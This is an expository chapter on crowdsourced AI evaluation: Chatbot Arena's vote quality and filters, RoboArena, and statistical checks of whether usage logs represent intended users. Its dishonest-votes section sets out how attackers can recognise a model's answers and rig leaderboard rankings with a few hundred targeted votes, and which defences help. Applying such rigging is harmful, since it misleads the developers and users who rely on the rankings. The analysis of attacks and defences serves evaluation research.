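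An operator with few votes can try to collect more of them on the pairs that are hardest to separate. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, choosing pairs this way took 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates against each other to a set precision, compared with 6,800 when pairs were chosen at random. The reduction was much smaller for estimating the overall scores (16,400 votes against 17,200). Because this method shows some pairs more often, the scoring formula has to give less weight to each vote on those pairs, or they will dominate the scores.

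### How good the votes are

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge a random sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students didn't know which model was which, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, looking up facts. They agreed with the visitor's vote 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

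Much of this agreement, which the paper describes as high, could be due to chance. Visitors and students all preferred GPT-4-Turbo in at least three quarters of the battles, so they would often have agreed even if they had ignored the answers and picked it at random that often. Leaving ties aside, chance would produce about 67% to 75% agreement between a visitor and a student. A single vote is therefore weak evidence about which answer was better.

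The ranking can still be right, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of votes. Visitors and both students agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was better than each of the other two models, although the students disagreed about which of the two came closer to it. The mistakes mainly made the gap look smaller. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of battles according to visitors, and in 87% and 89% according to the two students. These comparisons were easy, so the study doesn't show how well visitors can judge two models of nearly equal quality.

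### Filtering the votes and correcting for style

Arena hides the models' names so that people can't vote for a brand. According to its *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking. Some responses reveal which model wrote them, so the site originally discarded conversations containing words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI".

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records stricter filters from July 2025. Arena now uses a language model to detect prompts that try to make a chatbot identify itself, which account for under 4% of votes. It also limits the votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. Without that limit, a widely copied riddle could affect the ranking more than all the questions about medicine.

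In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues had proposed a test of this kind. It measures how surprising each vote is given earlier visitors' votes on the same two models, then combines the results across all of a person's votes. If one model usually wins 80% of its battles with another, a single vote for the weaker model has a 20% chance and means little, but ten in a row have a chance of about one in ten million. The test runs at five random moments during a person's first 100 votes, so people can't predict when to behave well.

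The researchers tried the test on 25 users who had plainly misused the site, for example by typing "hi" 100 times, and on 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 people, 13 of whom had misused the site. The paper reports this as a true positive rate of about 90%, but the test caught only 13 of the 25 users who had misused the site, or about half.

Arena says it removes users whose votes are "arbitrary, rather than based on the quality of the responses". But a test like this measures only how much someone disagrees with other voters, so a person who sincerely prefers blunt, two-line answers may look the same as someone clicking at random. The operator should read a sample of the removed conversations, as with the methods for finding trolls in training data, and publish the ranking with and without the filter.

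Voters also respond to how an answer looks. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction for four features: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. The correction adds these features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

**log-odds that A wins = score difference + sum of (effect of each feature × difference in that feature)**

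The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time when A's answer is 200 words longer, and 50% of the time when it is 200 words shorter. The log-odds are 0.405 in the first case and 0 in the second. The score difference is the midpoint, about 0.203, and 200 extra words add another 0.203. If the answers were equally long, A would win about 55% of the time.

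This correction helps when people mistake length for quality, but it can also remove real quality. A legal answer may be longer because it mentions an exception that the shorter one leaves out, and a numbered list may be the best way to explain how to change a tyre. The formula treats padding and useful detail the same way, so the corrected and uncorrected rankings measure different things. In August 2025 Arena also found that style affected votes on search differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it removed the correction from the search ranking while it studied the problem.

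### Arena's size and rules in 2026

By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. In February 2026, Arena itself reported a total of more than 5 million. Sacra's summary for investors, *Arena owns model feedback loop*, gives 82 million votes by June 2026. If both figures are right, Sacra must be counting votes differently.

Arena now runs separate rankings for text, code, search, images, video and other uses. It has also changed how it collects votes. Most visitors used to vote only if they had chosen to compare two models. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of single-model conversations into battles, and in May it began counting those votes. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, and more of them are about coding.

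That is probably a better sample of people who need an answer, since they came to use one model rather than to judge two. But Arena found two new biases in the votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias, much as it had for style. An operator who changes how visitors reach the voting screen should check for biases like these before combining the new votes with the old.

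*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out Arena's rules for listing a model. The model has to be available to the public, collect at least 1,000 votes and remain available for at least 30 days after launch. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. Arena has published the code that calculates the scores but only part of its data, so outsiders can check the formula but can't reproduce the full ranking. Arena sells evaluations to businesses, including the AI companies it ranks, which is a good reason for outsiders to want more of the data.

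Arena no longer relies only on votes. Since June 2026, it has ranked software agents partly by what happens while people use them, such as whether they download the agent's files or have to correct it. Arena has already had to fix two of these measures. One gave agents credit for correcting a mistake after a user had pointed it out, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that made none earned nothing. In September, Arena changed the measure to count every turn it could judge. The other measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command and had nearly the same flaw.

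In July 2026, Arena also began scoring models with reward models built from millions of past votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. Arena says this gives a new model a rating until human votes come in. This is a reasonable stopgap, but if people's standards have been rising, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues, a reward model trained on old votes may favor answers that no longer impress voters. Arena could check this by publishing the predicted score next to the score the model later earned from people.

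### Careless votes

Visitors come to Arena for free access to AI models, and nothing makes them vote carefully. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) simulated the effect of careless voting by taking 55,000 votes that the site had released, treating them as correct, and replacing some with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, one of the three test models rose from 39th to 34th among 64 models, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third kept its rank.

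The five-place change involved three models that together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes. They sat in the middle of the table, where scores were so close that a small amount of noise could change a model's rank. Random votes pull every result towards 50%, but on average they don't put a worse model ahead of a better one. The remedies are to collect more votes and report ranges rather than single ranks.

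Some disagreement comes from careful voters. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science undergraduates rate answers to broad questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, but their agreement was still low, with a kappa of at most about 0.27 for any quality they rated. On questions like these, an operator therefore can't identify careless voters by disagreement alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters for reasons, which would discourage careless clicking but might also discourage voting.

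### Dishonest votes

Votes deliberately cast against a model distort rankings far more than random votes do. If a model wins 52% of honest votes against a rival, but 5% of all votes go against it regardless of quality, its share falls to 0.95 × 0.52 = 49.4%, and the better model ranks below the worse one. The table shows the better model's resulting share for several true shares, assuming random votes split evenly.

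| True share | 5% random | 5% against it | 10% random | 10% against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 51.8% | 46.8% |
| 55% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.5% | 49.5% |
| 65% | 64.3% | 61.8% | 63.5% | 58.5% |

Dishonest votes for the weaker of two models reverse their order once they exceed 1 − 0.5 ÷ p of all votes, where p is the stronger model's share of honest votes. If the stronger model wins 52% of honest votes, this threshold is just under 4%. With 10,000 honest votes, it would lead 5,200 to 4,800, so about 400 dishonest votes would cancel its lead. If it wins 65%, the threshold is about 23%. Manipulation is therefore a problem mainly in close contests, but the contest for first place is often close.

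An attacker has to know which model wrote which answer, so hiding the models' names is the first defence, though not a strong one. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time. In their simulation of the site, it took 322 dishonest votes to move one model from fifth place to fourth and 1,880 to move another from fourth to first.

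The second attack would also have required about 120,000 prompts, because the chosen model seldom appears and the attacker has to keep asking until it does. Limits on use are therefore a valuable defence. If each account could send only 100 prompts a day, the attacker would need 1,200 accounts to finish in one day.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers can also change a model's rank by voting on other models, because the Bradley–Terry formula calculates all the scores together. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred dishonest votes were enough to raise a model's position.

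Min and colleagues then tested several defences. Blocking people who repeatedly cast the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest kind of rigging, but not from subtler kinds. Discarding votes for a model that past results suggested should have lost reduced the most effective attacks' gain from nine or ten places to six or seven.

That last filter can also discard honest votes. At its strictest setting, it removes any vote for the weaker model when the stronger one is expected to win more than 70% of the time. If the stronger model really wins 75% of votes, the filter would remove the other 25%, and the model would seem to win every time. Filtering votes based on the existing ranking also makes it harder for new votes to correct that ranking.

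Huang and colleagues told the site's operators about the threat in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and a test for malicious users, and it was adding logins and a further bot check. The operators also said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, which is mildly reassuring, though they might not have noticed a successful one. In October 2024 Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated votes past the bot checks, all of them ties to avoid affecting the ranking. Nobody has shown that a company has rigged the votes, but an operator can't rule it out from the votes alone.

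### Private testing and Llama 4

A company can also improve its position without casting dishonest votes. In April 2025 Meta publicised a high Arena score for a version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, that was different from the one it had released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and said they would tighten their rules.

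The voters in this case were honest, and they presumably liked the customised model's answers. The ranking was misleading because it applied to a model that the public couldn't get. Under the current rules, a company that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the version being tested is identical to the one it will release, and Arena will remove the model if the two differ.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), published later that month, examined about 2 million battles and found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third.

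Testing many versions can raise a score by luck alone. With 1,000 votes, a score is typically off by about 11 points. If a company tested 27 identical copies of a model and kept the best result, that copy would look about 22 points better than it was, enough to suggest that it would win 53% of battles against an equal rival. New votes after the release would reveal the error. But the versions usually differ, so a company can learn which tone or layout voters like and release the version that has it. New votes won't remove that advantage, because voters do prefer that version. Whether it is fair depends on whether the model's users share the voters' tastes.

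A company with more of Arena's data can also use it to prepare its models for the kind of questions the site's visitors ask. In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a model's win rate on an automated test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of its training mix instead of none. Another AI model judged the test, so the result doesn't show how far the model would have risen on Arena itself.

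Arena still allows private testing and defends it. Its *FAQ* argues that companies test many versions internally anyway, and that testing them on the site lets the public influence which one they release. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, an April 2026 version of Arena's policy, says that all companies may test several versions. Since September 2025, Arena has labeled models it tested anonymously "preliminary" after their release until enough new votes come in.

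These rules make it harder to benefit from luck but leave most of the inequality in place. Every company may test 27 versions, but few can afford to build that many. Arena shares conversations with companies whose unreleased models it tests, so companies that test more models also receive more conversations to learn from. The April policy also allows Arena to show new and leading models more often. Arena says its formula corrects for this, which is true of the scores, but small laboratories still receive fewer conversations. Arena could help readers judge the problem by listing next to each score how many private versions the company tested and how many conversations it received.

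### RoboArena

Robots are harder to compare than chatbots because nobody can reproduce exactly the same physical scene in a hundred laboratories. Researchers usually try to standardise everything, which limits them to a few tasks. RoboArena, by Atreya, Pertsch and their co-authors, instead let evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and surroundings, and required only that the two attempts within each comparison start from the same conditions.

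All seven universities had the same equipment: a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and several cameras, on a movable table. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random without telling the evaluator which they were. The evaluator arranged some objects, typed a task and ran the first policy, then put everything back and ran the second. The evaluator scored each attempt's progress from 0 to 100, said which policy was better and explained why. The policies ran on distant computers, so a company could enter one without handing over its software.

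The evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials. Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by their average progress across all trials and treated that ranking as correct. The ranking from pairwise votes came much closer to it than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

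The test somewhat favoured RoboArena, because the ranking treated as correct came from the same tasks as the votes, while the conventional evaluation used different tasks. The test shows that comparing two policies at a time can give nearly the same ranking as running all seven, with far less work, but it is weaker evidence that these tasks are the right ones for judging a robot.

### Allowing for hard and easy tasks

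The ordinary Bradley–Terry model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, which is clearly false when one evaluator asks for a block in a bowl and another for a folded towel. Atreya and colleagues therefore assumed that tasks fall into hidden groups of differing difficulty:

**chance that A is preferred = sum over groups of (group's share of tasks × chance A succeeds × chance B fails)**

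A policy's chance of success in a group of tasks depends on its general ability, plus any special strength or weakness in that group, minus the group's difficulty. The program estimates all of these from the votes, without anyone labeling the tasks.

Comparisons on tasks of middling difficulty are much more useful than those on easy tasks for telling which of two policies is better, so an operator with little robot time should choose more of them. Suppose policy A succeeds at an easy task 95% of the time and policy B 90%. A succeeds while B fails in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of comparisons, and the reverse happens in 4.5%, so their results differ in only 14%. On a harder task, where A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%, their results differ in 52% of comparisons.

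This model matched the correct ranking better than the ordinary one did. But by default it uses 60 groups, so it has to estimate 420 special strengths and weaknesses from only 612 comparisons. The method limits these estimates by penalising large values. I would trust its overall ranking more than its estimates of a policy's strength on one kind of task.

### When the better robot makes no more progress

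In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores. Sometimes the scores were equal but the evaluator still preferred one policy, and sometimes the evaluator preferred the policy that made less progress. In one case, both policies nearly closed a drawer, but one went straight to it while the other got distracted by plastic food. In another, both put a cup on the table, but one kept grabbing it afterwards.

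Most people would want the calmer robot in their kitchen, and a progress score can't capture that preference. But an evaluator might prefer a policy for its speed when the cup's owner would care more that the cup doesn't break. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both progress scores and preferences. A public robot site should do the same, for the same reason that Twitch Plays Robotics asked separately whether a robot had obeyed and whether people liked it.

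A language model combined the comments into a report on each policy, with links to videos so that readers could check its claims. The policies were fairly good at picking things up and putting them down but poor at wiping, folding and using tools, and the best-known one moved when an evaluator told it to "do absolutely nothing".

### Who evaluates, and who checks them

RoboArena gives evaluators a credit for each comparison they run of other people's policies. Each credit entitles them to one comparison of their own policy by other evaluators. A laboratory does about as much work as it would testing its own policy, but gets results from many more places. Several institutions also agreed to donate comparisons to researchers without a robot.

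Because of the credits, most evaluators are probably people who build robot policies. They choose tasks that interest other builders, and Atreya and colleagues encouraged them to vary the tasks as much as possible. The log is therefore useful for finding varied tests, but it is a poor guide to which jobs people most want a robot to do.

New policies must pass safety tests before they run on other people's robots. The operators first check that the policy's software sends and receives data in the right form. A specially trained evaluator then runs the policy on a few tasks, ready to step in if it might damage the robot. An open playground could use the same procedure, but it would also need to protect the robot from visitors' commands.

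Atreya and colleagues admit that they didn't study hostile evaluators. The risk of dishonest votes was low while the evaluators were a few research groups, many of whose members were also authors of the paper. It would be higher on an open site, especially a small one. With 612 comparisons of seven policies, each policy takes part in about 175. A policy that deserves to win 52% of them would lead by 91 to 84, and seven dishonest votes could cancel that lead. Evaluators aren't told which policy they are watching, but someone who has built one may well recognise how it moves.

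Every robot attempt leaves a video, which gives the operator a defence that chatbots lack. A second person, who doesn't know which policy was which or how the evaluator voted, could judge a random tenth of the comparisons from the recordings. The operator could then look more closely at evaluators whose votes often differ from the second person's. This wouldn't catch someone who moved the cup a little further away before the second attempt, so the cameras should also record the evaluator setting up the table.

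## Testing whether a log shows what people want

Commands and votes come from people who chose to visit a playground, but an analyst usually wants to know about people who didn't. Five checks can show how far a log supports conclusions about them. Concentration is a sensible check to run before paying for a reference sample, because it needs only the log.

### Concentration

The effective number of users is the number of equally active users that would give a log the same concentration as the real, unequal ones:

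**effective number of users = (total commands)² ÷ sum of (each user's commands)²**

Suppose one user sends 400 commands and 60 others send 10 each. The total is 1,000, and its square is 1,000,000. The squares of the individual counts add up to 400² + 60 × 10² = 166,000. The effective number of users is therefore 1,000,000 ÷ 166,000, or about 6, although 61 people used the site.

This greatly changes the margin of error. For a share near 50%, the usual 95% margin is about 1 ÷ √n, where *n* is the number of independent answers. A thousand would give a margin of 3 percentage points, while six would give 41. The 41-point margin assumes that each user always asks for the same thing. If users vary their commands, the true margin is between the two.

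*How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) uses the same formula on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to check whether a few very active agents were responsible for the attitudes it describes. In one version of the check, the researchers counted posts rather than sentences so that a long post wouldn't count more than once.

An analyst should also calculate the effective number of users for each popular command. If one user typed 81 of the 90 "spin" commands and nine others typed one each, the effective number for "spin" is 8,100 ÷ 6,570, or 1.2, even if the number for the whole log is high. The analyst should check judgements in the same way. In the last run of Twitch Plays Robotics, one of the 827 judges gave 3,963 judgements, which was enough to keep the effective number of judges below about 60.

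The log fails if the effective number of users is too small for the precision the analyst needs. For example, a margin of error of 10 points takes about 100 effective users. Giving each user equal weight helps, and in the first example it cuts the busiest user's influence from 40% to under 2%. But the result shows how many people want something rather than how often they want it, and a company planning for wear on a robot's motors may care more about how often.

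This check requires user identifiers. *RAW* (2026) notes that the public release of LMSYS-Chat-1M has neither user identifiers nor timestamps. Identifiers that only roughly match people, such as internet addresses, will give only a rough result.

### Self-selection

A log with thousands of equally active users can still mislead if people who want one thing are more likely to visit than people who want another. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error:

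**error = correlation between being recorded and the answer × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × spread of the answers**

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that the data include. The spread is the standard deviation, which is √(p × (1 − p)) for a yes-or-no answer, where *p* is the true share of yeses.

The formula follows from algebra. Each person in the population gets a 1 if the data include them and a 0 if they don't. The sample's average minus the population's average equals the covariance between this 1 or 0 and the person's answer, divided by *f*. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both spreads, and the spread of the ones and zeros is √(f × (1 − f)). Dividing by *f* gives the formula above, which requires only that the recorded answers are accurate.

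Meng applied it to the 2016 US presidential election. At a rough guess, the polls in the final weeks reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. By comparing a large survey with the election results, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a poll and supporting Donald Trump. The error in Trump's share is then −0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about −2.5 percentage points, which is typical of a random sample of only 400 people. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers would have been less than 0.1 points. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same formula to a poll for the 2024 election and finds that the problem remained.

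On a playground the correlation could easily be larger. Suppose a company has a million customers, and 20% of them mainly want a robot to play with. If 2% of these customers visit the company's playground, compared with 0.75% of the others, the site gets 4,000 playful visitors and 6,000 others. If each gives one command, play makes up 40% of the log, twice its true share. Although the correlation is only 0.05, the 10,000 visitors estimate that share about as accurately as four customers chosen at random would.

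More visitors don't fix this. If advertising doubles attendance in both groups, the site gets 8,000 playful visitors and 12,000 others, and play still makes up 40% of the log. In Meng's formula, the second term shrinks as *f* grows, but the correlation rises from 0.050 to 0.071, which cancels the improvement. The usual margin of error falls from 1 point to 0.7, so the analyst becomes more confident in the same wrong estimate. Extra visitors would help only if they came mostly from the groups that had stayed away.

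The same thing happened to two very large surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, Nature, 2021) compared three surveys with official records of how many American adults had received a first dose.

| Survey | Typical size | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
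| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points too high |

In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of 10 people. The Axios-Ipsos survey's margin of error reflected its uncertainty much better, and included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Small surveys aren't always accurate, though. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure.

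Bias in a log can also distort the changes it shows. The large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising because their errors grew over the spring. They also ranked the states poorly in March, though much better by May. For India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for a survey with a median size of 25,000 and 14% for one with a median size of 2,700.

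Bradley and colleagues could measure these errors because health authorities had counted the vaccinations. Nobody has counted what people want from a robot, and the correlation can't be estimated from the log alone, because everyone in the log visited. An analyst can still ask how much self-selection it would take to overturn a conclusion:

**visiting ratio needed = odds in the log ÷ odds in the population**

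Suppose play makes up 40% of the log, and the analyst wants to claim that at least 30% of customers want it. The odds, meaning the share who want play divided by the share who don't, are 0.67 in the log and 0.43 for the claim, a ratio of about 1.6. If customers who want play are more than about 1.6 times as likely to visit as the others, the claim is false. A difference that large is plausible on a site presented as a playground, so the log alone can't support the claim.

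The operator can also ask visitors about something already known for the intended users, such as their age group or which product they own. A large mismatch shows that the visitors are unrepresentative. A match is only mildly reassuring, because visitors may be the same ages as the intended users and still be much keener on robots.

### Filtering

Suppose 3,500 of the 10,000 commands in a log are play or attacks that the analyst wants to leave out. A filter removes 90% of these but also 5% of the rest.

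| | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play or attack | 3,500 | 3,150 | 350 |
| Other commands | 6,500 | 325 | 6,175 |

**contamination = unwanted commands left ÷ all commands left**

Here it is 350 ÷ 6,525, or 5.4%, down from 35%. That may be good enough for a broad summary, but the 350 commands are the ones the filter couldn't recognise, not a random remnant, much like the subtle abuse that defeated the filters in SafetyMix. If 200 of them are the same phrase, that phrase will make up 3% of the filtered log and may appear among the most popular requests. The analyst should therefore read the most popular requests as well as calculate the average.

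The 325 sincere commands that the filter removed can matter more. Suppose 500 of the 6,500 sincere commands came from people writing in a second language. The filter removed 200 of these, perhaps because their short, blunt wording looked rude, and only 125 of the other 6,000. It still removed 5% of sincere commands overall, but 40% of those from second-language writers and 2% of everyone else's. The second-language writers' share of sincere commands falls from 7.7% to 4.9%, and anything that mainly they wanted will seem less popular than it is.

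To find out whose commands the filter removes, someone has to label a random sample taken before filtering and calculate the rate for each group:

**wrongful removal rate = group's sincere commands removed ÷ all the group's sincere commands**

Fifty sincere commands from each group would be enough to reveal a difference as large as the one in this example, since the filter would remove about 20 from one group and one from the other. If the site doesn't know who its users are, the analyst can compare commands by language, by length, or by whether the visitor is new or returning. The filter fails if it removes sincere commands from one group at several times the rate of another, or if a small change in its settings changes the order of the most popular requests.

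The filter should label commands rather than delete them, since an analyst at a toy company, for example, would want to keep the playful ones.

### Comparing with a reference sample

A reference sample is a set of commands collected separately from people chosen to represent the intended users. The robot company could pick 300 customers at random from its sales records, pay them, and let them command the same robot through the same interface. Payment attracts people who wouldn't visit for fun. The instructions shouldn't suggest what to ask for, or the commands will again reflect the company's own ideas.

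For a single kind of request, the comparison is simple. The margin of error in the reference sample is:

**margin = 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ number of people)**

If 20% of the 300 customers ask the robot to play, the margin is about 4.6 percentage points. A log in which 40% of users ask for play is far outside that margin, so it fails the check.

To compare all kinds of request at once, Hicke and Tomlinson used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

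**divergence = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q ÷ m)**

Here *p* is the share of one kind of request in the log, *q* is its share in the reference sample, and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*. The result is 0 when the log and the sample have the same mix of requests and 1 when they have no kind of request in common.

The divergence is hard to interpret by itself. If play and chores are the only kinds of request, and play makes up 40% of the log but 20% of the reference sample, the divergence is only 0.035, even though play's share is twice as large in the log. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with two groups of Bing Copilot users. Its mixture of subjects had a divergence of 0.28 from that of infrequent users, but only 0.19 from that of the most active ones. An analyst with only one reference sample can split it in half at random many times and measure how far apart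 the halves usually are. If random sets of the log's users, each the size of one half, are usually further from the reference sample than the halves are from each other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

People's existing histories can be a cheaper source. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studies how people ask chatbots subjective personal questions. Because WildChat may not reflect everyday use, the researchers also analysed several years of chat histories donated by 52 people. For a share near 50%, the margin of error with 52 people is about 14 percentage points, so such a sample can show that a log is badly distorted but can't give the true figure precisely. People willing to donate their histories may also be unusual.

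A reference sample needs checking too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with vaccination records for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 percentage points, and most of the surveys overestimated the vaccination rate. Axios-Ipsos did well in the United States partly because it drew on a panel that had recruited members by post and given tablets and internet access to those who lacked them. If a company emails its customers a link and studies the 3% who reply, its sample is mostly self-selected, as a public playground's users are.

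If the log and the reference sample differ because some groups visited more than others, reweighting may help. Each user gets a weight:

**weight = group's share of intended users ÷ group's share of the log's users**

Suppose programmers make up 60% of the log's users but only 10% of customers. Each programmer gets a weight of 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.17, and each other user gets 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25. If 55% of the programmers and 17.5% of the others ask for play, the unweighted share is 40%. The weighted share is 0.10 × 55% + 0.90 × 17.5%, or about 21%, close to the 20% in the reference sample.

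The correction makes the data less precise because it counts a few people much more than the rest. The formula for the effective number of users measures this loss of precision if weights replace the command counts. With these weights, 1,000 visitors give about as much precision as 490 equally weighted visitors.

Reweighting works only if the visitors from each group want the same things as the members of that group who stayed away. The non-programmers who visit a robot site may be the ones who love gadgets, and giving them more weight would then amplify their tastes. Weighting for education and race did not stop the Census survey from overestimating vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May.

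Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of Axios-Ipsos using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey's weighting largely did. This made the estimate 1 point worse, but it was still only 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey, so choosing people carefully had helped more than weighting. An operator also needs to know something about the visitors to calculate any weights. As *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out, WildChat's users are anonymous and their demographics are unknown, so they can't be reweighted by age or education.

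Weighting can't correct for the absence of a group that never visited, because there are no commands from that group to multiply. Suppose 20% of the company's customers are over 75 and none of them visited. If 21% of the other customers want play, the share among all customers could be anywhere from 17%, if nobody over 75 wants it, to 37%, if everyone over 75 does. Only recruiting some older people can narrow that range, and even a few can help. When Bradley and colleagues dropped the 21 people without home internet access, about 1 in 50 respondents, from one Axios-Ipsos round, the estimate moved half a point further from the truth.

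### Asking users and leaving out the busiest

A log can come from the right people and still misrepresent what they meant. After a random selection of runs, the operator can ask whether the robot did what the user had typed, and whether the result was what the user wanted. Someone who typed "jump" to get a robot over a mat might answer "yes" and then "no". The useful figure is:

**mismatch = runs that obeyed the command but missed the outcome ÷ all runs that obeyed**

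Suppose 120 users say the robot obeyed, and 30 of them add that they didn't get what they wanted. In a quarter of these runs, the user's words were a poor guide to the outcome they intended, so a list of popular commands would not reliably show what people want.

Many users won't reply when the operator asks whether they got what they wanted. If the operator asks 500 users, and 150 say yes, 50 say no and 300 don't reply, 75% of the answers are positive. But the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on what the other 300 would have said. It is better to ask fewer users and follow up with those who don't reply. If the answers still seem random, the operator can use the shuffled control from Twitch Plays Robotics to test whether they are related to what the machine did.

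Users' answers are easier to interpret if the operator also asks why they came. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* describes LMSYS users as people who came to evaluate models. A tester who wanted to find a mistake may be pleased when the model makes one.

The analyst should then repeat the whole analysis without the heaviest users to see whether they decided the result, since the concentration check shows only that a few people could have. In the first example, suppose the busiest user typed "jump" 400 times and a tenth of everyone else's commands were "jump". The command makes up 46% of the full log but 10% of the log without that user.

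*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) did this on a much larger scale. Community Notes lets volunteers add context to posts on the social network X, and shows a note to everyone once raters who have often disagreed find it helpful. About 1.3 million people had given 184 million ratings, and a fifth of these people gave roughly 80% of the ratings. Nudo and colleagues reran X's published algorithm without the most active raters.

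Without the top ten raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes rated helpful lost that status, or about 3%. To compare the lists, the researchers used a measure called Jaccard similarity:

**similarity = items on both lists ÷ items on either list**

Removing 10,000 people, about 0.8% of the raters, lowered the similarity for notes rated unhelpful to 69%. (The paper gives a much smaller percentage, apparently because of a misplaced percent sign.) The most active raters were also more politically polarised than the rest, so their influence wasn't neutral.

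Some of this change may have happened because the algorithm had fewer ratings. An analyst can separate the two effects by going back to the full log, removing the same number of commands at random, and comparing the results. If eight of the ten most popular commands stay on the list after either kind of removal, the similarity is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%, both times, and the heaviest users probably did not cause the change. If the list changes much more without the heaviest users, their tastes are driving it. They may still be exactly the people a company wants to serve, so the company should report both results rather than leave those users out without saying so.

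### Choosing a use

A log that fails some of these checks can still be useful. Meng stresses that data quality depends on the purpose, and a biased log is often good for finding failures. If one troll gets a robot to hit its own camera, the operator has found an important failure, even if the troll is unlike most users.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took 100,000 WildChat conversations, had newer models write a new final reply to each, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. Their estimates differed from the rates in real ChatGPT use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would do better, where guessing would give 50%. An old and unrepresentative log can therefore show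 roughly how common a failure is, but it is a weak basis for choosing between models. A disastrous failure that happens once in 10 million conversations also probably won't appear in a sample of one million.

A log doesn't have to be representative to be useful for training, as long as a trusted test set shows that the new version serves the intended users better and there is protection against a few people steering the system. Self-selection matters less for ranking when the same system wins at every kind of task. The analyst can check whether the ranking holds by reweighting the votes to match the mix of tasks in the reference sample. If the order changes, separate rankings for each kind of task are less misleading than one overall list.

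| Use | Checks needed first | What the log can then support |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | Repeat the failure, and keep play and attacks in the log | That a failure can happen, and very roughly how often |
| Estimating demand | All five | Shares for the groups that came, with a range for those that didn't |
| Training | Concentration and filtering, then a trusted test set | Changes that improve results on the test set |
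| Ranking | Concentration, a repeat without the heaviest voters, and a reference sample of tasks | Clear differences between systems on those tasks |
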